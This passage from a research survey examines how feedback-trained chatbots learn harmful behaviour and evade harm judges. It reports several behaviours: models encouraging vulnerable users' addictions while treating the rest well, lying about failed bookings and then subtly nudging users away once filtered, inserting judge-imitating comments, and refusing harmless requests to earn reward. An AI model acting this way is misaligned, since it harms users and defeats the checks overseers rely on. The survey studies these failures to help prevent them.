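| Politics | A user asks a politically loaded question | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users. A second language model, instructed to take the user's perspective, rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They then trained the chatbot on these labels with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from single replies labelled good or bad, and used the updated chatbot in the next round.

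The starting model behaved well except in some cases in the advice setting. But harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one therapy conversation, the trained model told a pharmacist with a gambling addiction that taking medication from work and selling it was a clever plan. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed the same kinds of behaviour.

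The simulations were unrealistic in ways that rewarded harm. The booking tool always failed, and trying something harmful led to a good experience. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to measure how often it would.

Ratings from real users suggest that some of these incentives exist outside simulations. Sharma and colleagues studied Claude conversations and found that users gave a thumbs up more often than the baseline when their beliefs had actually become distorted, but much less often when their value judgments or actions had. Users therefore seem to reward some harms and punish others, although they often rate a reply before they know its consequences.

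### Harm to 2% of users

Few real therapy patients would reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users rated replies highly when they supported the user's harmful habit, and the others did not. The chatbot received notes on each user, as if from earlier sessions. The notes implied that gameable users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

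When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage their habits while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This selective behaviour gets the highest possible rating because it satisfies both groups. It also barely affects averages, since 98% of the model's conversations would look fine even if it harmed every gameable user.

Because the notes might have made gameable users too easy to identify, further experiments used other cues, with equal numbers of gameable and non-gameable users. In one, the groups differed only in their favourite colour, and the model learned to encourage the users who liked red. In another, both groups started with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It acted harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users, and mistakenly did so in 20% of conversations with the others, who would not have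 rewarded it.

The favourite-colour result shows that the model needs little insight into its users. Liking red doesn't suggest that a person is easy to exploit, but the ratings happened to be higher when the model encouraged users who liked red, and training reinforced the pattern.

Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before answering. It almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and only rarely described exploiting the user. This reasoning is weak evidence for or against intent, because the prompt contained repeated demands for reasons and written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer. The ratings explain the behaviour without assuming intent.

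### Filtering the training data with a judge

A developer might hope to keep the benefits of user feedback by removing harmful conversations before each update. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations, and compared four versions of this filter:

- The judge received a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour, and the researchers discarded the conversations it flagged.
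- The judge worked from a written set of principles instead.
- The judge rated harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded every conversation that scored above 2.
- The judge received the general instruction again, but the researchers added flagged conversations to the thumbs-down examples instead of discarding them.

Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best. The 1-to-5 rating and the use of flagged conversations as bad examples each had some advantage, but these advantages were not additive when the two were combined.

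In the booking task, the filters stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The model then learned to nudge users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This happened even though the judge could see the failed tool call and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception.

The nudges may not have been worse than the lies, since a traveller who has decided against a trip doesn't arrive at the airport without a ticket. But users would probably discover a false booking eventually, while they may never recognize a doubt about the weather as a nudge. A developer who tracked only the rate of lies would conclude that the filter had worked.

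In the booking and advice settings, much of the harmful behaviour was subtle enough to pass the judge. In therapy and politics, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but training on the remaining borderline ones still made the model harmful. A mildly approving reply to a gambler may look acceptable by itself, but if such replies keep earning thumbs up, training makes approval more likely in general, including the strong approval that the judge would have flagged.

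Adding ordinary safety data to each round did not solve the problem either. Harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only slightly, even when this data made up 75% of the training examples.

### Benchmarks that barely moved

Williams and colleagues ran the trained models on two tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and on toxicity prompts scored by Perspective. The scores often stayed close to the original model's, even when every user in training was gameable. When only 2% of users were gameable, the scores no longer differed from the original model's. Mixing safety data into the training improved some models' benchmark scores, but the therapy model remained harmful.

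Models carried the harmful behaviour over from the situations used for training to new topics within the same setting, and sometimes to other settings. For instance, a model trained on advice consistently lied about bookings. The benchmarks seem to have missed the behaviour mainly because their prompts contain few of the cues that trigger it. A quiz question or an unfinished sentence from the web gives the model no sign that it is talking to somebody who wants approval.

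### From a filter to a tail objective

The experiments did not include a tail objective. A filter that discards flagged conversations only stops training from reinforcing them, while a CVaR term would make them less likely. A tail objective might therefore work better than a filter against the kind of overt harm that the judge recognized in therapy conversations. The ratings also rewarded harm directly, an incentive that training on a harm score alone would not create.

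The comparison with the filtered models is closer when the developer combines a tail penalty with a reward for user satisfaction. Below the tail threshold, only the satisfaction reward and the KL penalty matter. In the booking task, a lie pleases the user but scores as harmful. An honest report of the error and a nudge both score as safe, but the nudge displeases the user less. A policy trained on both signals would therefore move from lying to nudging, as the filtered models did.

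The filter that used flagged conversations as thumbs-down examples is closest to this combination, since it also trained the model against conversations the judge had flagged. The model learned to divert users from booking under that filter too. A tail penalty could plausibly have the same weakness, although CVaR weights conversations differently from thumbs-down examples.

### Recognizing harm to a minority

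A tail objective should help protect users when a model harms only 2% of them, because it doesn't average their harm with everyone else's results. This protection depends on whether the scorer recognizes the harm. Suppose α is 1%, so the tail is the worst-scoring 1% of conversations. If the scorer rates the harmed users' conversations as the worst, they fill the entire tail. If it rates them like all the others, they make up about 2% of the tail, the same as their share of the population.

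In the evaluation by Williams and colleagues, the judge failed to count encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful when the notes did not mention that the user was gullible. They estimate that the judge could then have reported a harm rate of at most about 85%.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how such information changes the safety ratings of advice about health and personal finance. They collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used another language model as a judge to rate their safety from 1 to 7. Professionals in the two fields wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. Without a profile, the judge rated the answers at about 5 (safe). With the profile of a highly vulnerable user, it rated the same answers at about 3 (somewhat unsafe). For users with low vulnerability, the ratings stayed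 the same or rose.

Kempermann and colleagues did not check these ratings against a panel of experts, and a profile full of risk factors may by itself make a judge rate more strictly. But the difference went in the same direction for all three models in both fields. The researchers also added up to five facts about the user to the question, choosing either those users would be likely to disclose or those professionals considered most relevant. Neither choice fully closed the gap. A scorer given only the conversation would therefore lack some of the information needed to recognize the harm.

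Giving the scorer everything the policy sees is a reasonable first step, but the favourite-colour experiment shows a limit. The policy in that experiment had learned from many ratings what a red armband meant. A scorer reading the same notes would have had no reason to treat the user as vulnerable, so it would have had to recognize the harm in the advice itself. That is easier when the advice is about drug use than when it is about a new handbag.

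### Refusal as a way to a good score

A policy can also satisfy a harm scorer by avoiding difficult subjects. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many of their earlier models gave the same exaggerated responses to all remotely sensitive questions. Some recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

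They attribute this to how easy it is to refuse. A model can score well on a harmful request just by recognizing it and declining, which takes much less skill than answering helpfully. Consistent with this, the policy's harmlessness scores rose during training to the top of the range found in the human comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed well inside the range.

The way Bai and colleagues collected the data contributed to the problem. In conversations meant to provoke harm, crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two replies, so the model could learn what to avoid but had few examples of excellent replies to harmful requests. The researchers would have preferred a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help partly solved the problem.

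More recent experiments make the incentive easy to calculate. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Their simplest reward checked only whether the model had refused:

| Type of request | Points for refusing | Points for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
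| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

If a request is risky with probability p and otherwise harmless, refusing earns 3p − 1.5(1 − p) points on average, and answering earns the negative of that. Refusing is therefore better whenever p exceeds one third. The main training set contained 234 risky and 415 harmless requests, so 36% were risky. A model that couldn't tell them apart would earn 0.12 points per request by always refusing and lose 0.12 by always answering. In a second training set with 260 ambiguous requests, always refusing would earn 0.72 points and always answering about zero.

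A model that told the requests apart would score much higher, about two points per request on the main set. But the reward also deducted 0.01 points per word, so a 100-word answer lost a full point while a short refusal lost almost nothing.

A larger vision-language model then checked the replies for reward hacking, which included needless refusals, stock phrases and generic answers. The next table gives the share of replies it flagged on requests with clear labels. The second reward gave points for words shared with a reference answer, and the third also gave points for naming things visible in the image.

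| Model size (parameters) | Refusal check only | With reference answer | With image keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Reward hacking was less common in larger models, but it did not disappear. When the reward included the refusal check, the 32-billion-parameter model did worse than its starting version on 55% of requests. In several settings, including the smallest and largest models trained with this reward, hacking was more common among replies whose reward had risen than among all replies, which suggests that training created new failures as well as keeping old ones.

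The reference answers probably account for most of the improvement over the refusal check. Yao and colleagues also changed the points for refusing and answering, but by those points alone, refusing would still be better whenever the probability of risk exceeded about 36%, barely above the earlier one third. Adding image keywords then made results worse at every size, though only by 7 to 11 of the 320 test requests. This may be because a model can easily mention a visible object without using it to answer the question.

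These rewards were hand-written rules, and the evaluator was a model, not a person. Learned judges can have a similar effect. Lee and colleagues rewarded two chat models for low harm probabilities on harmful prompts and for not refusing other prompts. On a test of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the effect on refusals depended on the model. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B refused 18% before training and 48% and 77% after two training runs, while Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 29% to 26% and 16%.

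Lee and colleagues also added a reward for helpfulness. With it, the Llama model answered ordinary instructions better than the starting model did, according to a language-model judge. But the Qwen model still refused 70% and 27% of the harmless prompts in its two runs. Being helpful on ordinary tasks doesn't guarantee that a model will engage with a sensitive one.

A model trained only on attacks can learn to refuse requests that aren't sensitive. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) reports a policy that learned to begin its responses to harmless questions with refusals, including a school maths problem about children following an ice cream truck. *MAGIC* (2026), which trains an attacking and a defending model against each other, adds a separate penalty for refusing safe requests to keep the defender from refusing everything.

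Optimizing the tail can push a model further toward refusing, because the tail is likely to include some sensible conversations about suicide or delusions that the scorer wrongly rates as harmful. Refusing to discuss these subjects would immediately lower those conversations' scores. A person who turned to the chatbot in a crisis would then get no help, and the harm score would reflect this only if the labellers of the scorer's training data had marked unhelpful refusals as harmful.

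## How can one tell whether training removes the harm a scorer misses or adds to it?

A falling harm score means that the policy produces less of the harm the scorer recognizes, but the score doesn't measure the harm it misses. A developer needs an independent judge to measure missed harm, and has to track both its amount and its share of all remaining harm, because the two can move in opposite directions.

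### Concentration and escape

Suppose a policy gives 1,000 harmful replies to a fixed set of prompts. The scorer catches 900 of them and misses 100. The table shows two ways training could change these counts.

| | Caught | Missed | Total | Missed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Concentration | 90 | 60 | 150 | 40% |
| Escape | 90 | 150 | 240 | 62.5% |

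In concentration, the harm the scorer misses decreases but becomes a larger share of the remaining harm. In escape, the missed harm increases. The score improves by the same 90% in both cases.

The missed share of harm rises whenever training removes caught harm faster than missed harm, as one would expect from training against the scorer, so a rising share doesn't prove escape. A falling total doesn't rule out escape either, since the total falls from 1,000 to 240 in the third row, where escape occurs. The total also counts every harm equally. If each missed harm did 20 times as much damage as a caught one, the escape in that row would raise total damage from 2,900 units to 3,090.

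### Jev's errors before training

Lee and colleagues measured both quantities while training chat models against Jev, a commercial classifier from TypeSafe. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes Jev as a "decision model", which returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The language-model judges in that comparison cost 16 to 325 times as much as Jev.

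Lee and colleagues asked Jev whether a reply meaningfully helps cause harm, and used the probability of "yes" as the harm score. They focused on confident misses, which are harmful replies that Jev rated safe with at least 93% confidence. A developer can send uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge, but nobody rechecks the confident ones.

Before any training, Jev scored 1,609 replies that people had already labelled. It confidently missed 30 of the 267 harmful replies, or 11.2%, and never confidently rated a harmless reply as harmful. On the same test, Jev's next version had 29 confident misses and again no confident false alarms.

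This is better than the false-alarm rates assumed in earlier examples, but with no false alarms among about 1,340 harmless replies, the true rate could still be as high as 0.2%. If only one reply in 1,000 is harmful, that would mean two confident false alarms for every harmful reply.

Other classifiers made some of the same misses as Jev. Llama-Guard-3, an open safety classifier from Meta, confidently missed 15 of Jev's 30, and WildGuard missed 16. If their errors were independent, Llama-Guard-3 would have shared only about three. Raising the required confidence to 99% would cut Jev's confident misses to 1.9% of harmful replies but would also send 63% of all replies to the stronger judge.

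### Missed harm during training

The researchers trained two policies, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, for 300 steps. At each step, each policy wrote eight replies to each of 32 prompts, and the algorithm reinforced replies that scored better than others to the same prompt. About 40% of the prompts were harmful requests, for which the reward was one minus Jev's probability of harm. For the other prompts, the reward was higher when the policy didn't refuse.

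Two reference judges scored the replies for measurement only. The main one was Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier from Alibaba, and the other was gpt-oss-120b, an open language model from OpenAI. Lee and colleagues compared the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299. The table gives their results for four Llama runs, with harmfulness judged by Qwen3Guard. Harmful replies and the missed amount are percentages of all replies to harmful prompts.

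| Reward | Harmful replies | Missed amount | Missed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability, main run | 10.3% → 3.0% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 14.3% → 18.1% |
| Jev's probability, second run | 13.9% → 4.0% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 12.5% → 32.1% |
| Jev's yes/no verdict, first run | 17.1% → 16.5% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 14.1% → 23.9% |
| Jev's yes/no verdict, second run | 19.5% → 12.4% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 10.3% → 30.2% |

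With Jev's probability as the reward, the amount of missed harm fell in all 11 runs on the two policies, and the 95% interval for the change excluded zero in seven. Measured with gpt-oss, the amount fell in ten of the 11. The share of harm that was missed usually rose at the same time, so the typical result was concentration, though its strength varied between runs. Missed harm fell by 64% and other harm by 72% in the main run, compared with 25% and 78% in the second.

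The yes/no reward came from the same judge and gave the policy 1 if Jev's probability of harm was below one half and 0 otherwise. The amount of harm the scorer missed then rose by 1.5 percentage points in one run and 1.7 in the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

HarmBench, a common benchmark, would not have revealed this. The share of its harmful requests that succeeded fell from 28.7% before training to about 16.5% in both yes/no runs. A second benchmark, StrongREJECT, showed only a slight sign of the problem. Its harm score rose from 0.018 before training to 0.021 and 0.022 in the yes/no runs, but fell to 0.009 and 0.013 in the runs that used the probability as the reward.

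One likely reason for the difference is that the probability still varies among the replies that Jev passes. Suppose the harmless replies among them average a harm probability of 0.01 and the harmful ones 0.05. The probability reward then slightly favours the harmless replies, whereas the yes/no reward gives both kinds a 1. Lee and colleagues did not report this comparison, so the explanation is untested.

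They did find that the yes/no reward gave the policy less to learn from, because the algorithm has nothing to compare when all eight replies to a prompt earn the same reward. This happened for 92% of harmful prompts with the yes/no reward and for 70% to 75% with the probability as the reward.

The evidence against yes/no rewards comes mainly from one policy, because the researchers did not test Jev's yes/no verdicts on Qwen. With yes/no verdicts from another judge, GPT-4o-mini, the missed amount rose in both Llama runs and fell slightly in both Qwen runs, but none of these changes was statistically significant.

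For the Llama runs with yes/no rewards, the researchers also analyzed medical and mental-health prompts separately. With Jev's verdicts, missed harm as measured by Qwen3Guard rose by 5.2 and 6.7 points on these prompts and by just over one point on the rest. The researchers chose this split after seeing the results, and gpt-oss's measurements showed no significant change on the health prompts. If the pattern is real, missed harm rises more on subjects where severe harm to users is a particular concern.

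### When the reference judges disagree

Lee and colleagues also ran the training with WildGuard's probabilities in place of Jev's. Measured with Qwen3Guard, the amount of harm that WildGuard confidently missed stayed near 0.2% in both runs. Measured with gpt-oss, it rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run, a significant increase, and from 1.18% to 1.54% in the other.

The first run resembles the escape row in the example above. Dividing the amount of missed harm by the missed share gives the total harm, which by gpt-oss's count fell from about 9.8% of replies to 3.0% while the missed harm doubled. HarmBench results again improved greatly, with attack success rates of 4.0% and 6.3% in the two runs.

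The dispute is over the replies described earlier that open with a refusal and then supply what the user asked for. Qwen3Guard rated only 18 of 310 such late replies unsafe. It may share a weakness with WildGuard, since both are safety classifiers, or gpt-oss may be too strict. The researchers did not have people label replies from these runs, so it is unclear which explanation is right. A developer who used only Qwen3Guard would not have seen the disagreement.

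### Graded and yes/no rewards in other experiments

Experiments outside safety training have often favoured coarser rewards. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to make fewer factual errors. A reply earned 1 if a checker found no contradiction with retrieved documents and 0 otherwise. In long answers, 45.8% of this model's claims were false, compared with 51.7% for a model trained on a graded factuality score. Training on the graded score also reduced general answer quality far more.

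*Echo-N1* (2025) reports that discrete rewards delayed reward hacking in a model trained for empathetic conversation. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can happen. Reward models often give different scores to equally good replies, and a policy can learn to produce whatever raises the score.

Viswanathan and colleagues built a reward model that scored answers mostly on correctness but gave slightly higher scores to answers with hedging words. A policy trained on the raw scores eventually answered a riddle with "a casino possibly a nightclub but likely a casino". When the researchers grouped similar scores into levels and used only the level as the reward, the policy hedged less and stayed more accurate.

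These results are compatible with the escape that Lee and colleagues found. Small differences in score help if they reflect real differences in quality or harm, but mislead if they reflect style. Jev's probabilities were well calibrated before training, so small differences between them probably carried some information.

Where the cut-off sits also matters. The factuality reward was strict, since a single detected error lost the point. Jev's yes/no reward accepted any reply with a harm probability of up to 50%. Viswanathan and colleagues also tried a cut-off at the median score, though not in training, and it separated good replies from bad much less reliably than their levels did. Lee and colleagues tested only the two extremes, not rewards with three or five levels.

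None of the three experiments that favoured coarser rewards measured missed errors separately from caught ones. A yes/no reward could lower the total number of errors and still leave some that the scorer misses.

### What the human audit found

The reference judges make mistakes too. Lee and colleagues had two people label 200 replies from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs trained on Jev's probability. The sample included 60 replies that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had rated unsafe or controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for only eight of these 60 (13.3%), including two of the 18 that Qwen3Guard had rated unsafe, the category used in the table above.

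Qwen3Guard's estimate of missed harm was therefore seven to nine times too high, if the human labels are right. But those labels are not very reliable. Cohen's kappa between the two annotators was 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The share of the 60 replies counted as harmful is 33.3% if one annotator's label is enough and 0% if both must agree.

Qwen3Guard also missed some harm. People found harm in two of 83 substantive replies that both Jev and Qwen3Guard had passed. Most replies in these runs were refusals, so this comes to about 0.1% of everything both judges passed. Late in these runs, Qwen3Guard flagged about 1% of replies as harm that Jev had missed. People would confirm roughly a ninth of those, which is also about 0.1% of replies. Based on these very small numbers, Qwen3Guard may overlook as much of Jev's missed harm as it correctly identifies.

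A constant error would not change the direction of a trend, but the audit covered only the end of training, so it could not show whether the error was constant. In one of the audited runs, Qwen3Guard's estimate of missed harm fell from 1.69% to 1.04%. If people would have confirmed 5% of the early cases and 11% of the late ones, the true amount would have risen from 0.08% to 0.11%. Labelling replies from both periods would show whether missed harm rose or fell.

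If the true amounts in the main run were a ninth of Qwen3Guard's estimates, missed harm fell from about 0.16% to 0.06%. Detecting that fall with 80% probability in a random sample would take about 16,000 human-labelled replies from each period. People can label far fewer if they concentrate on replies that at least one judge flagged and substantive replies that every judge passed, and then reweight the results.

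### Errors that judges share

In the audit, people labelled ten replies harmful that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them. Two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both caught the same one and missed the rest. With so few cases and so much disagreement between the annotators, the models may be right about some of the other nine. Still, a stronger reference judge would barely have changed the result.

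Rao and Callison-Burch found the same pattern on a larger scale. They compared Jev with three fast, low-priced language models on about 5,000 judgments of essays, chatbot replies and other texts. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Again, some of the supposed errors may reflect rating conventions that the judges had no access to.

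Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express such overlap as an effective number of judges. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Five open models, each prompted in two ways, served as ten judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, yet their errors correlated at 0.60 on 300 pairs of replies from a safety dataset. The same calculation makes these three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. These equivalents describe how precisely the judges' average error rate can be known, not how accurate a majority vote would be.

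Choosing judges from different companies gives limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, but also when they are more accurate. In the comparison by Hossain and colleagues, frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as those from one company.

Adding weaker models worked better. On the safety pairs, a group of six frontier models and five small open ones was worth 3.1 judges. Its majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the three frontier models from different companies.

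If the reference judge overlooks some of the same harms as the scorer, missed harm can appear to fall when it has risen. Suppose that the scorer misses 100 harms before training and the reference judge recognizes 40 of them. After training, the scorer misses 150, but the reference judge recognizes only 30 because most of them are of a kind that both overlook. The developer sees missed harm fall from 40 to 30, although it has grown by half.

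### Judge accuracy and the depth of exploitation

In mathematics, an answer key is a trustworthy reference for which replies are wrong. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school maths problems. The reward was a language-model judge's probability that the answer was correct, and the judge did not see the answer key. A miss here is a wrong answer that the judge accepts.

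The table shows results for the smaller, 0.5-billion-parameter model under five judges. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well each judge ranks correct answers above wrong ones before training. The model solved 33% of the test problems at the start.

| Judge | AUC | Wrong answers accepted, before → late in training | Test problems solved at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 45% → 99% | 9% |
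| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 27% → 89% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 28% → 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 27% → 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 16% → 47% | 33% |

Under every judge, the policy produced more wrong answers that the judge accepted after training, but solved no more test problems. This escape occurred even though the reward was a probability, so a graded reward alone does not prevent it.

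Most of the accepted answers were fluent solutions with a wrong plan or an arithmetic slip, and none contained obvious tricks. The strongest judge accepted one that gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, judges with a higher AUC tended to be exploited less deeply (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family of models, the larger judge was also harder to exploit. But judges of similar size and accuracy from different families, such as OLMo-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, differed considerably. Wang could not determine whether the speed of exploitation depends on the judge's accuracy or on the gap in ability between judge and policy.

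Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found a similar pattern with much larger Gemini models and harder problems. In their ordinary training runs, the reward kept rising while accuracy eventually fell. Less than a third of the way through training, the policy had learned to insert comments imitating the judge into about 90% of its answers. When the judge was weaker, the policy exploited it sooner.

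Accuracy on a fixed test set still doesn't reliably predict what happens in training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that model-based checkers of maths answers were more accurate than rule-based ones in static tests but more vulnerable to reward hacking. Wang also looked for a better predictor than AUC, but the candidate that did best on eight pairings did not outperform AUC on three new judges. A developer therefore has to measure misses both before and during training.

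Escape happened in most of Wang's experiments but was uncommon when Lee and colleagues trained on Jev's probability. Jev's greater accuracy, with an AUC of 0.95 on its safety test, may explain some of the difference, but the tasks also differed. A policy can easily learn to refuse harmful requests, which avoids nearly all harm, including harm the scorer would have missed. There is no similarly easy way to answer maths problems correctly. Wang's 0.5-billion-parameter model showed no clear improvement within 150 steps even when it was rewarded according to the answer key.

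A conversation with a user in crisis may be more like the maths problems, because a good reply takes skill and a refusal can itself do harm. If the scorer penalizes refusals in these conversations, as it should, the policy loses its easiest way to reduce missed harm.

### What a tail objective would change

Lee and colleagues trained on the average reward. Liu and colleagues argue for CVaR because very safe replies can offset rare harmful ones in an average. But a tail objective like CVaR ignores a harmful reply that the scorer confidently rates as very safe.

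Late in the main Jev run, an objective that looked only at the worst 1% of replies to harmful prompts, as scored by Jev, would have given zero weight to every confident miss. Qwen3Guard classified 3.0% of the replies as harmful. Confident misses, which Jev gave a harm probability below 7%, made up 0.54% of the replies. The other 2.5% had a harm probability of at least 7%, so theTAIL threshold would also have been at least 7%, above every confident miss.

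A tail objective treats all replies that score below its threshold as equally harmless, so there it behaves like the yes/no reward that led to escape. Its advantage is that its threshold falls and can eventually reach the misses with the highest scores, while the yes/no cut-off stays at 50%.

Ignoring small differences between low scores could also help if the differences reflect tone or hedging, as in the riddle example, because a tail objective does not train the policy on them. But if the differences reflect harm, the objective discards the information that probably helped reduce missed harm in the Jev runs. A developer can check whether they reflect harm before training by having people label substantive replies with very low scores and testing whether the harmful ones score higher than the rest.

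Stronger optimization is a separate concern, because switching to CVaR without adjusting β makes the KL penalty relatively weaker. Lee and colleagues tested stronger optimization once, by raising the learning rate to 2.5 times its usual value while keeping Jev's probability as the reward. The amount of missed harm still fell, from 1.91% to 0.77%, while its share rose from 17.7% to 31.2%. That run produced concentration rather than escape, but its reward still distinguished between low scores, which a tail objective would not do.

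## What happens when the harm comes after the conversation has been scored?

A second judge can find harm that the scorer overlooked, but both read the same text. Delayed harm, which appears only after the scored conversation ends, may leave no sign in that text. A user may slowly come to depend on the chatbot, act on a delusion it encouraged, or leave a job on its advice. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people reported following a chatbot's suggestions about health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

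A scorer can at best predict delayed harm from the conversation. Suppose that 1,000 users have identical conversations about leaving a job. One of them later suffers 100 units of damage, and the others suffer none. Nothing in the text distinguishes that user, so even a perfect scorer gives every conversation a score of 0.1, the average damage.

| | True damage | Perfect prediction from the text |
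|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CVaR at α = 1% | 10 | 0.1 |
| CVaR at α = 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 |

The average is right, but CVaR is far too low, and the gap grows as α shrinks. If more than 1% of all conversations score above 0.1, a tail of 1% or less contains none of these 1,000 conversations.

### Harm that shows in a single conversation

Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single conversations with Claude, so they mainly rated the potential for harm. They could often see that potential in Claude's replies, for example when it confirmed a user's belief in a coordinated conspiracy. They could see whether harm followed only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation. About 0.048% of conversations contained signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and 0.018% contained signs that a user had acted against their own values. Some users had sent partners or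 relatives a message Claude had drafted, then returned to say they regretted it.

Sharma and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds, since a person who regrets a message may never go back and tell the chatbot. Distorted beliefs are even harder to count, because most users who had adopted one still held it and expressed no regret. The researchers detected no cases of distorted value judgments, but people may not notice this kind of harm until years later.

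A judge can detect other harms by reading the whole conversation. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users with 30 combinations of psychological vulnerability and conversational aim. Each simulated user had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810. Concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on, most steeply with users who showed signs of mania or psychosis.

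Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that filters that check one response at a time miss most of this harm. However, a judge that rated each turn detected much of it. The average of its ratings correlated at 0.87 with the rating of the whole conversation. The audit can't measure how often such conversations occur, because the simulated users were instructed to provoke failures. And because no real people were involved, it measured what the chatbots wrote and not what happened to anyone afterward.

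Dependence can also show in a conversation's text if the user describes it. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to emotionally attached users, includes conversations in which the simulated user expresses near-total dependency. Real users may describe it elsewhere. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) analyzed posts from two Reddit forums about the risks of AI, including one from a person who reported being addicted for about a year. Such posts are weak evidence of how common dependence is, but they provide accounts of harm that a scorer given only chat logs would never receive.

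### Harm that takes weeks to appear

A scorer that rates each conversation separately cannot detect changes that are visible only across conversations. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 386 conversations between GPT-4.1 and 110 people who talked to it weekly for four weeks. Over that time, the model asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions. When the distress came from within, it increasingly set boundaries or referred them to outside help instead of challenging what they said. A single reply without a question looks harmless, and a referral may be the right response, so the drift isn't necessarily harmful.

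The effects on users are even harder to see in a transcript. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. At the end, people who had spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, socialized less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels.

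These associations don't show that heavy use caused the harm, because participants chose how long to chat, and lonelier people may have chatted longer. The study also had no group without a chatbot. It did assign conversation types at random, and among heavy users, non-personal conversations went with more emotional dependence than open-ended ones. One assigned topic was how historical events shaped modern technology, and a chat about that would contain nothing for a harm scorer to flag.

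In a larger experiment, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) controlled the chatbot's behaviour directly by changing the model's internal activations. They made it seek or avoid a personal relationship with the user, to varying degrees, and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

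After the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and increased over the month, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues found no benefit to psychological or social health. They conclude that short-term ratings overestimate how much people will approve of such behaviour later.

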